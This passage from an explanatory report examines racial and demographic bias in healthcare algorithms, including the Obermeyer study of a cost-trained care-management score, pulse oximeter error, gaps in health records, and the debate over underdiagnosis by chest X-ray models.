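*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) offers a partial solution, which is to build a statistical model of how the true outcome produces the label. Where little is known about that process, an analyst can vary the assumptions and see how much the predictions change. In the invented example, the analyst could try rates between $1,400 and $2,000 per condition for Black patients and see which patients gain or lose a place.

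### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a different label would reduce the bias. They trained three new models in the same way, without using race, on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

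| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are defensible by the usual standards of performance, since each does best on the outcome it was trained on and reasonably well on the others. But the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubles from the first model to the last, where it reaches 26.7%. That figure is a more realistic guide to what a new label could achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the last model had to predict illness from the previous year's claims.

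The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the patients, inputs and training method but replaced cost as the label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Some of this improvement probably reflects the choice of measure, because the new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions.

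Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias can be fixed without new statistical techniques. Someone who knows the field still has to decide what to predict and then find data that measure it.

### The small correction by doctors

Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a statement included in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it described the cost model as one of many elements in choosing patients and "the doctor's expertise" as the most important. The study had data on the doctors' role because most of the patients the system referred to doctors scored below the automatic threshold.

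The patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made the group 26.9% Black.

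The enrolled patients were also no sicker than if they had been chosen at random from patients with similar scores. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% under random choice and 6.4% if patients had been chosen by predicted illness. These figures are an imperfect measure of doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on rules about practice site, nursing home residence and continuous insurance, and doctors may have known things about their patients that the data did not record. Doctors also had little opportunity to help sick patients below the 55th percentile, because the system never prompted them to consider those patients.

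### Cost, illness and benefit

Optum also defended the algorithm by welcoming the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Healthcare Finance News. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable. Care management is partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. When an insurer is estimating next year's claims, cost is the true target, so there is no label bias.

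Accurate cost prediction is a weaker defence when the score decides who gets a nurse. The researchers cite evidence that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on primary care and help at home, so any savings would have to come from avoidable costs. The patients ranked as highest-risk by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. Even a hospital that wanted only to save money might therefore lose little by predicting illness instead of total cost.

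But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives hypertension the same weight as heart failure, and it leaves out diseases that no doctor has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the second problem with a national survey that tested everyone's blood for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had diagnosed it. Scores based on diagnoses alone were miscalibrated by race and ethnicity when diabetes found by the blood tests was also counted, even though the model had race and ethnicity as inputs. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go undiagnosed, the real gap at the hospital's threshold was larger than one condition. The blood pressure and laboratory results help because they do not depend on a recorded diagnosis, although they exist only for patients who had the tests.

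The sickest patients may also not gain the most from extra care. Someone with advanced cancer may be gravely ill but gain little from a care management nurse, while someone with uncontrolled diabetes and no regular doctor could gain a great deal. If H₁ is a patient's illness with the programme and H₀ is the illness without it, the expected benefit is E[H₀ − H₁ | X], but no record contains both values for one person. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most, and their proposals rely on that assumption too.

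*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels cannot fully solve this problem. Even a perfect measure of how ill patients became would not show how ill they would have been under different care. A hospital could estimate the benefit of a place by offering places at random to some patients near the threshold and comparing them with the rest of that group. The study of the cost score has no such evidence, so although it establishes that the score understated Black patients' need, it does not establish how much health they lost as a result.

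### Commercial scores since 2019

On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth. They called on the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. By then, Obermeyer was working unpaid with the developer on a better score. The 84% reduction was still experimental, and the researchers hoped to build it into a later version.

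Some competitors responded by defending their own products. In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its models on Medicare patients, using measures similar to those in the study, and reported no indication of racial bias. Milliman says its models do not use past costs as an input and make limited use of procedure codes. Leaving out past costs removes one way that low spending can lower a patient's score, as in the invented model that used only the number of conditions. But diagnoses also depend on access to care, and Milliman was testing its own products.

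The software company Arcadia says it looks for the patients most likely to benefit from care management. Its score combines predictions of total expense, avoidable emergency visits and unplanned admissions. Those labels are closer to what such programmes can prevent than total cost alone, but all three describe a patient's risk, not how much the programme would reduce it.

Obermeyer has since studied how to correct such biases as well as find them, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, he discussed how far the industry had come since his study.

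In the interview *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026), Optum's chief executive, Patrick Conway, spoke of using data to find patients' clinical needs earlier, and of an internal board that reviews AI with patient quality and safety as its first principle. The score that Obermeyer's team studied also had the stated aim of predicting health needs, but its training label was cost. A hospital therefore has to ask a vendor which label a score was trained on.

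Buyers may have to press vendors for this information themselves. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) urges health system leaders to demand transparency from vendors as the federal government narrows its own requirements, and provides sample contract clauses and a pre-purchase checklist.

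## How do gaps in measurement and records become wrong predictions?

A hospital that replaces cost with a count of chronic conditions as its prediction target still relies on someone to find and record those conditions. The model's inputs depend on the same work. A device may measure some patients inaccurately, an illness may never be recorded, and some patients may be missing from the data. These defects bias predictions in different directions.

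### Devices that misread some bodies

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the tissue and measuring how much is absorbed. Melanin, a pigment in the skin, also absorbs some of the light. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) quotes a laboratory team that had tested oximeters for 20 years, mainly on people with light skin. The team suspected that manufacturers had calibrated most devices on light-skinned people too.

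Researchers check an oximeter against the directly measured oxygen saturation of arterial blood drawn at about the same time. The dangerous error is occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter shows an acceptable figure (above 92%, in one common definition) while the true saturation is below 88%. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Sjoding and colleagues found this error nearly three times as often in Black as in White intensive care patients. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* reports that Henry and colleagues put its probability at 3.6% for White hospital patients, 6.2% for Black patients, and 6.6% for both Asian and American Indian patients. In children, *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found rates of 5.8% for White patients and 9.6% for Black patients, based on 9,023 pairs of readings.

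The children's oximeters read too high by an average of 3.5 percentage points for White patients and 4.3 for Black patients. Even a difference of less than one point can matter, because occult hypoxaemia depends on the extreme readings. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87%, and the device reads 2 points high on average with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of readings will be above 92%. If the average error is 3 points instead, the share rises to 25%. A wider spread has a similar effect. With an average error of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, the share is 23%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found that Black patients' readings had both a larger average error and a wider spread.

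The size of pulse oximeters' accuracy gap between skin tones is less certain than its existence. A systematic review described by Healio (2025) found that readings were less accurate on darker skin in 30 of 44 studies. But many hospital studies pool devices from several manufacturers, a criticism made in the Masimo paper, and use race as a stand-in for skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* avoided both problems by testing five specific devices on 903 patients in English intensive care units and measuring skin tone with a spectrophotometer. All five devices read too high when oxygen was low. The harm to patients is harder to establish. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with occult hypoxaemia fare worse than others, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions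 about racial disparities in its clinical effects.

Suppose a warning score uses oximeter readings as an input and is trained on the deaths that followed. It will associate a reading of 93% with the average risk among patients in the data who had that reading. If most of those patients are White, and Black patients more often have dangerously low oxygen despite a reading of 93%, the score will underestimate Black patients' risk. An evaluator could find this error by comparing predicted and actual deaths in each group.

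The error is harder to find when the label also comes from the oximeter. Sleep clinics often count a breathing disturbance towards the severity of sleep apnoea only if the patient's oxygen reading drops far enough. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two existing cohorts. The share of disturbances that met the criterion of a 4% drop in oxygen was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. There was no comparable gap when disturbances were scored by heart rate. In Black participants, the heart-rate measure was associated with cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen measures were not. This suggests that the oximeters were missing real disturbances.

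If every counted event had to meet the oxygen criterion, the same breathing would be recorded as 18 events an hour in a White patient and about 14 in a Black patient. With the usual cut-off of 15, the White patient would be diagnosed with moderate disease and the Black patient with mild disease. A model trained on such diagnoses would underestimate severity in Black patients, but its predictions would look accurate when tested against diagnoses with the same error.

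The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter readings. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test new devices on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone. The final version will replace guidance from 2013 (FDA, 2025) but will not bind manufacturers. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing the guidance was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Testing on healthy volunteers is also imperfect, since the agency's advisers thought that poor circulation, common in very ill patients, explained part of the difference in performance.

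### Illness that nobody records

Even when devices work, a patient's record can be incomplete because the patient was never tested or was treated at several institutions. Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, cite evidence that poorer patients may receive fewer diagnostic tests, and that poorer patients, immigrants and people with psychosocial problems are more likely to get care from several institutions. Suppose a tool identifies diabetes by looking for three visits with a diabetes code. It would identify a patient with four such visits to one hospital but miss a patient with two at each of two hospitals, because neither hospital would have a record of three.

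An invented example shows the effect of unequal testing. Two groups of 100 patients each include ten with a disease. The hospital tests 80 patients in Group A and 50 in Group B. The test is never wrong, and the hospital chooses whom to test without regard to illness. It records untested patients as not having the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 10 |
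| Patients tested | 80 | 50 |
| Recorded cases | 8 | 5 |
| Risk that the model learns | 8% | 5% |
| Rate in new records from the same hospital | 8% | 5% |

A model trained on these records predicts that Group B is healthier. As with the cost score, leaving group membership out of the inputs might not prevent this. The model underestimates risk by half in Group B and by a fifth in Group A. If the hospital offered screening to anyone with a predicted risk above 6%, it would screen Group A and leave out Group B, even though Group B has more undiagnosed cases.

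A test set drawn from the same records would also show rates of 8% and 5%, so the model would look perfectly calibrated. To see the problem, the evaluator would have to look at the rate among patients who were tested, which is 10% in both groups (8 of 80 in Group A and 5 of 50 in Group B).

That check works only because illness did not affect who was tested. If doctors tested people in Group B only when their symptoms were obvious, the same 50 tests might find eight of the ten cases. The rate among tested patients would then be 16%, and a model trained only on those patients would overestimate the risk in Group B. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, by Perets, Stagno and colleagues, describes a related problem called informative presence, in which people in poorer health have more data on record. Whether someone was tested is therefore partly a sign of how ill they seemed.

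In real records, nobody knows the true number of cases. Gianfrancesco and colleagues discuss a study of hospital records in which Hispanic and Latino patients appeared to have a lower overall burden of disease than patients of European ancestry or African Americans. The difference could be real, or it could reflect poor access to care and language barriers. It would be a mistake to treat every difference between groups as proof of faulty records. When Perets and colleagues reviewed research on bias in health records, they excluded 45 papers that showed a difference between patient groups without evidence that bias had caused it.

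### When the missing entry is an input

Unequal recording can also weaken one of a model's inputs while leaving its label fairly reliable. Family history, for example, enters the record only if the clinician asks and the patient knows the answer. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, found that the family histories on record at two large US health systems differed by patients' sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

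*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines how such differences affect predictions of colorectal cancer. It uses data from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69% Black and the rest White, recruited mainly at community health centres in 12 southeastern states. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years.

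A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for White participants but by 0.98 for Black participants, for whom it had no detectable predictive value. The researchers built two models with the inputs of an existing risk tool, such as age, sex, screening history and smoking. The model without race multiplied everyone's odds by 1.26 if they reported a family history, which was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. The other model included race as an input and let the weight on family history vary by race, which gave multipliers of 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among people with no reported history, it also gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

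The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration in both groups. It also raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half of the sample from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black patients would qualify if doctors used the scores to prioritise screening. Adding race barely improved the ranking of patients, because knowing a patient's race does not reveal whether that patient's mother had cancer. The AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611.

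Zink and colleagues regard under-reporting of family history as an important cause of these results, though not the only one. Under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.74 and 0.98. If half of Black participants' family histories were missing at random and the rest were correct, a true multiplier of 1.74 would still be measured as about 1.66, because people with an unreported history would make up only about 6% of those with none on record. False reports could weaken the link much further. The results held when the researchers coded family history in other ways and controlled for income, education and insurance, but those checks cannot identify which reports were wrong. The 1.38 probably also reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment.

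Race adjustment is controversial, particularly in formulas for lung and kidney function, and this study supports it only under certain conditions. The most important is a reliable label, because adding race can make label bias worse, as it did in a model of cost. Adding race can therefore correct for poor recording of a risk factor, but it can also reproduce poor recording of the disease. Zink and colleagues warn about biased labels and say that adding race may also not help if the model overfits, meaning it learns chance patterns in its training data. Their results held when they used other definitions of the cancer outcome.

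Another study of colorectal cancer provides some support. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built four models of recurrence after surgery from the records of 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients.

### Patients who are few, or filtered out

A small group can have little influence on a model even when its records are accurate. Suppose an abnormal blood result means a 20% risk of deterioration for 900 patients and a 40% risk for 100 others. A model that cannot distinguish the groups will learn the average risk of 22%, which is 2 percentage points too high for the large group and 18 too low for the small one. If the result indicated a lower risk in the small group than in the large one, the model would overestimate the small group's risk, so under-representation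 alone does not determine whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk.

Genetic testing has overestimated some patients' risk of disease. Gianfrancesco and colleagues describe how patients of African or unspecified ancestry were misdiagnosed because laboratories had classified harmless genetic variants as disease-causing. The laboratories knew too little about how genes vary between populations. Simulations showed that including African Americans in the comparison groups could have prevented the mistake.

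Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, looked for demographic imbalances in 690 scores and rules that clinicians use to diagnose patients, predict outcomes or guide treatment. All came from MDCalc, a popular medical website. The median instrument was developed on just 853 patients. Overall, 73% of participants were White and 55% were male, and men outnumbered women in 242 of the 374 instruments analysed by sex. Compared with the US population, White people were over-represented and Latino people under-represented.

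The comparison with the US population is imperfect because many instruments come from other countries and some concern diseases that affect one sex more. The right balance of women and men also varies by country. The Kruis score for irritable bowel syndrome was developed on a group with more women than men, which fits the disease's pattern in Western countries, but in Asia the condition is about equally common in both sexes.

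Developers can also lose patients after enrolling them. The outcome in 177 of the instruments (26%) depended on follow-up after the first visit, and in 70 of those, researchers had to contact at least some patients by telephone or see them in person. The Canadian CT Head Rule study, for example, excluded patients whom the investigators could not reach. People without a reliable phone, transport or a shared language are harder to reach, so this kind of exclusion can remove them even if the original sample was balanced. Obra and colleagues call all of this potential bias because they examined how the instruments were developed, not their accuracy in each group.

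Requiring complete records can exclude far more people. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, started with 49,694 pairs of children at a Philadelphia hospital, each made up of a newly obese child and a similar child of healthy weight. They kept only pairs in which both children had suitable weight measurements at two visits and recent insurance information. That left 4,777 pairs, less than a tenth of the original.

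They trained four types of model to tell the obese children from the others using demographic details and 70 patterns of diagnosis. All four models performed slightly better for the groups where the researchers had expected them to perform worse. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.79 for Black children and 0.74 to 0.76 for White children. It was 0.79 to 0.80 for children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 0.74 to 0.76 for other children.

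To find out why, the researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time among the children and measured how far the AUROC fell. An earlier diagnosis of asthma was the most useful input in three of the four models. Black children made up 25% of the sample but 49% of those with that diagnosis, and children on Medicaid made up 32% of the sample but 47% of those diagnosed. The researchers hypothesize that the models did better in these groups because the informative diagnoses were more common there. This is plausible, but shuffling shows only which inputs the models relied on, not what caused the gap between groups.

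The result is a reason not to assume that a model must do worse for disadvantaged patients, but it applies only to children with complete records. Children whose families change clinics or miss check-ups may never have two suitable measurements, and the test data came from the same filtered sample. The models could therefore work well for poor children who see a doctor regularly but badly for those who don't.

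### Patients who never arrive

Hospital records contain only people who reached a hospital. Gianfrancesco and colleagues warn that for some groups these records may include only the more severe cases. Suppose 100 insured and 100 uninsured people have chest pain, and ten in each group are having a heart attack. All the insured people go to hospital. The 50 uninsured people with the mildest pain stay at home because of the cost, and one of them is having a heart attack. The hospital records ten heart attacks among 100 insured patients (10%) and nine among 50 uninsured patients (18%).

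A model trained on these records would be accurate for uninsured people who come to the hospital. If a free clinic that saw everyone with chest pain used it, the model would overestimate the clinic patients' risk and might send many of them for unnecessary tests. Poor access to care causes both this error and the opposite one in the testing example. Heart attacks in people who stay home are missing from both the training data and the test data.

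Selection can also favour people who have the time and means to supply information. Some models predict outcomes that patients report themselves, often through an online portal. Gianfrancesco and colleagues note that these patients tend to be younger, richer and White, so a model developed from their answers at a university hospital may not work at a community hospital with mostly poor, minority patients. The study of the cost score covered only insured patients, so it could not show how the score would rank uninsured people.

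One way to study these effects is to test a model on a different population. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) took a model developed on surgical patients at Stanford and tested it on 397,150 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. The model predicts prolonged opioid use, defined as a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. The rate of prolonged use was 14.7% in the Stanford data and 34.3% among the veterans.

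The model's AUROC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among the veterans. It differed little by ethnicity (0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others). The model performed worst for patients who had taken opioids before surgery, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.68 for those who had not. It also underestimated risk for these prior users when it predicted a probability below 60%. A hospital using the model to decide who needed help coming off opioids would have missed some of the patients at greatest risk.

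The researchers then retrained the model on the veterans' own records, which raised its overall AUROC to 0.82, but the gap between patients with and without earlier opioid use remained. That gap also appeared when they tested a different learning algorithm on the veterans, although some other gaps grew or shrank.

This experiment shows that the Stanford model did not transfer well, but it doesn't show why. The veterans may have been at higher risk, or their doctors may have prescribed more freely. The Veterans Health Administration is also a large integrated system, so it may record prescriptions that Stanford would miss when its patients got them elsewhere. In that case, part of the difference between 14.7% and 34.3% would come from recording, and the model's predictions would also have been too low for some of Stanford's own patients.

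## Do image-reading models miss more disease in underserved patients?

Models trained on the largest public X-ray collections miss more disease in some underserved groups, including Black patients at two American hospitals. An X-ray shows the inside of the body regardless of what a doctor has written down, but the models learn to read it from labels, most of which come from radiologists' reports. Gaps in measurement and records can therefore mislead these models too. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in missed disease comes from the models and how much from the patients and labels used to test them.

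### Sick patients called healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) began the argument with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford Hospital (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) (112,120). They trained a 121-layer neural network on each collection and on all three combined. The network received only the image, not the patient's age, sex or race. Its average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best published results of the time.

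The study focused on the label "no finding", which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. A model underdiagnoses a patient when it gives this label to someone who has one of those diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore the false positive rate for "no finding". The researchers applied the same threshold to all patients and averaged the results of five training runs.

In the Boston collection, the model missed disease more often in women than in men, and more often in patients under 20 than in any other age group. The rate was also higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The comparisons by race and insurance leave out about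 100,000 X-rays, because the hospital's data included those details only for patients admitted to intensive care.

The pattern was weaker in other image collections. A supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, describes the underdiagnosis rate in the Stanford collection as only slightly higher for women than for men. In the NIH collection, the model missed more disease in men and in patients over 80. That result may be unreliable, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

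Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that if these groups' images were simply harder to read, both kinds of error would rise together. They concluded that the models are biased towards calling these patients healthy. This is a good argument against random error, but it doesn't show what causes the bias. However, they also found that when the model called a patient healthy, it was more likely to be right for women and young patients than for men and older patients, because fewer of the women and young patients were ill.

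### Could the patients explain the gap?

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the experiment could not show that the algorithm was at fault. They first noted that the patient groups differed. In the Stanford collection, 7% of X-rays of White women over 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 21% of X-rays of Black women under 40.

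An invented example shows how such a difference can produce missed illness. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common on X-rays without disease as on X-rays with it. If p is the share of a group's X-rays with no disease, the chance that an X-ray with this shadow shows no disease is 4p / (4p + 1 − p). That is 23% when p is 7%, and 52% when p is 21%. A model that can estimate a patient's age from the image will learn something close to these two figures. With a threshold of 50%, it will call every younger woman with the shadow healthy and every older woman with it sick. The probabilities are correct for both groups, yet all the missed illness is among the younger women. (Even the best possible model would make this error.)

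A model that used only the shadow would give the two women the same result, so a different base rate would not have this effect on it. For the effect to occur, the model must detect some sign of the group in the image, or the groups must differ in the kind or severity of their disease.

The critics' second objection concerns the test labels. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in a group are ill but doctors miss ten of them, so the records label 30 as ill and 70 as healthy. The table compares a model that reproduces these labels exactly with one that detects every illness.

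| | Reproduces the labels | Detects every illness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients called ill | 30 | 40 |
| Missed illness, judged by the labels | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| False alarms, judged by the labels | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 |
| Illness actually missed | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The labels hide the first model's errors, as medical records can when patients are tested unequally. The second model makes no mistakes but appears to raise false alarms in 14% of healthy patients. A biased test set can therefore also make a fair model look unfair.

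Neither of these models shows the excess of missed illness that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured, but a less exact model could. If doctors often dismissed faint shadows in these patients, a model might learn to ignore such shadows, including some that the doctors had caught. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call this bias amplification, and they suspected it because earlier research had found that doctors underdiagnosed some of the same patient groups.

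Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction in that explanation. To take the measured gap at face value, one has to assume that the test labels are mostly right in every group. But the researchers divided the images between training and testing at random, so the training labels would be mostly right as well, and the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them. The labels are also noisy. Software produced them by reading the radiologists' reports, and when its developers compared its output with radiologists' own annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect.)

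The original researchers replied to this critique and to a second one, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022). According to a short summary by Lee (2022) in *Diagnosis*, they agreed with several of the points about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be dealt with before anyone uses such models on patients. Their original paper had already argued that missing more disease in Black patients would disadvantage them even if the reason were a lower prevalence of disease.

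The critics have the stronger argument about causes. The 2021 study cannot separate a faulty model from a difference in age, disease or labelling, and any of these could explain why the two kinds of error move in opposite directions. But the critique does not disprove that the model missed sick patients. If a hospital used the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, a sick 25-year-old labelled "no finding" would wait longer whatever the cause of the error.

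### The critics' own test

Three members of the critics' group and a colleague then measured how much of the gap differences between the patient groups could explain. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained the same type of network on the Boston and Stanford collections. At the Boston hospital, Black patients were on average five years younger than White patients, and 38% of their X-rays were labelled "no finding", compared with 29% for White patients. The researchers resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence.

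The table gives the share of images with disease that the model missed, before and after this balancing. Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, Boston, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Any disease, Boston, balanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Any disease, Stanford, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Any disease, Stanford, balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
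| Pleural effusion, Boston, original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston, balanced | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford, original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford, balanced | 22% | 20% | 28% |

Balancing removed most of the racial gap for "no finding" in Boston and all of it at Stanford. This is strong evidence that age and prevalence caused much of the original result. A hospital still could not ignore the gap, because its real patients are not balanced. At this threshold, the model would miss disease in 25% of the Boston images from Black patients who had it.

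The gap for pleural effusion hardly changed. In the balanced Stanford images, the model also ranked Black patients less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for White and 0.88 for Asian patients. In Boston, its AUROC was no lower for Black patients than for White patients, so the problem there seems to be where Black patients' scores fell relative to the common threshold. Ranking accuracy also differed between groups in the NIH collection. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer* (title shortened) is a 2026 study of methods for reducing these differences. Its uncorrected model had a median AUROC gap of 0.052 between the best- and worst-served age groups and 0.031 between the sexes.

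Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's X-rays. The gaps stayed almost the same, which suggested to them that the gaps came from the make-up of the test set rather than from anything the model had learned. This test is less convincing than the balancing experiment. The same software labelled both collections, so any labelling error common to both would still be present when the models were tested on the other hospital's X-rays. Balancing cannot correct such an error either.

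### Why the cause matters

Two of the critics developed their argument into a general scheme in *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023). The paper distinguishes between group differences in how common a disease is, how it looks on the image, and how people label it. Each kind of difference may be legitimate or unfair. As a rough test, a difference is legitimate if one would expect it to persist in a setting without bias.

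The age pattern at Stanford is a difference in prevalence. If younger people do have less chest disease, developers can train the model as usual and may want to include age as an input, since forcing the model to ignore it would make its predictions worse. But if younger patients look healthy in the data only because many sick ones could not get to the hospital, the model will be miscalibrated wherever access is better. In that case, developers should collect more data or rebalance what they have.

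A difference in presentation means that the same disease looks different in different groups. Breast cancer, for example, may look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. The model has to learn both appearances, and the disease may be harder to see in one group than in the other, so a gap in performance is weak evidence of a fault. The way hospitals take images can have a similar effect. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, notes that the direction in which the beam crosses the chest may affect how findings appear, and that this direction is closely tied to the patient's condition. If a hospital used the less revealing view more often for one group, rebalancing the data would not restore the missing detail. Jones and colleagues doubt that unfair differences of this kind have any general remedy except better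 data.

If the software that labels images from radiology reports read English well but Spanish badly, a model trained on its labels could learn to associate the marks of a particular hospital's scanner with the wrong diagnosis. More data labelled by the same software would repeat the error, so someone would have to relabel the images consistently.

Jones and colleagues warn that observed data alone cannot distinguish a legitimate difference from an unfair one, so developers need to know how a dataset was created. The effusion gap, for example, could reflect how the fluid looks, how radiologists described it or how well the network learned. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists who read the same Stanford X-rays disagreed with the majority about equally often in every subgroup, and concludes that noisy labels were probably not a major cause of bias. This is evidence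 against random errors in the labels as a major cause, but weaker evidence against systematic ones, because radiologists can agree with one another and all be wrong.

### Reading race from an X-ray

Several of these explanations require the model to recognise a patient's group from the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally assumed nobody could identify from medical images. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital. The networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

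The researchers then looked for an explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The patients' diagnoses reached only 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, made little difference. The networks still performed well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as the whole.

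A disease model could use race as a shortcut, which is a feature that happens to accompany a disease or its absence in the training data and that the model uses instead of signs of the disease itself. If "no finding" is more common among Black patients in the training data, a model can reduce its average error by predicting that label more often for images that resemble those of Black patients.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that images contain the information needed for this shortcut, but not that disease models use it. They state that their work established no new disparities in performance, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. They base the second claim on their own result combined with earlier reports of disparities, including the one in dispute here.

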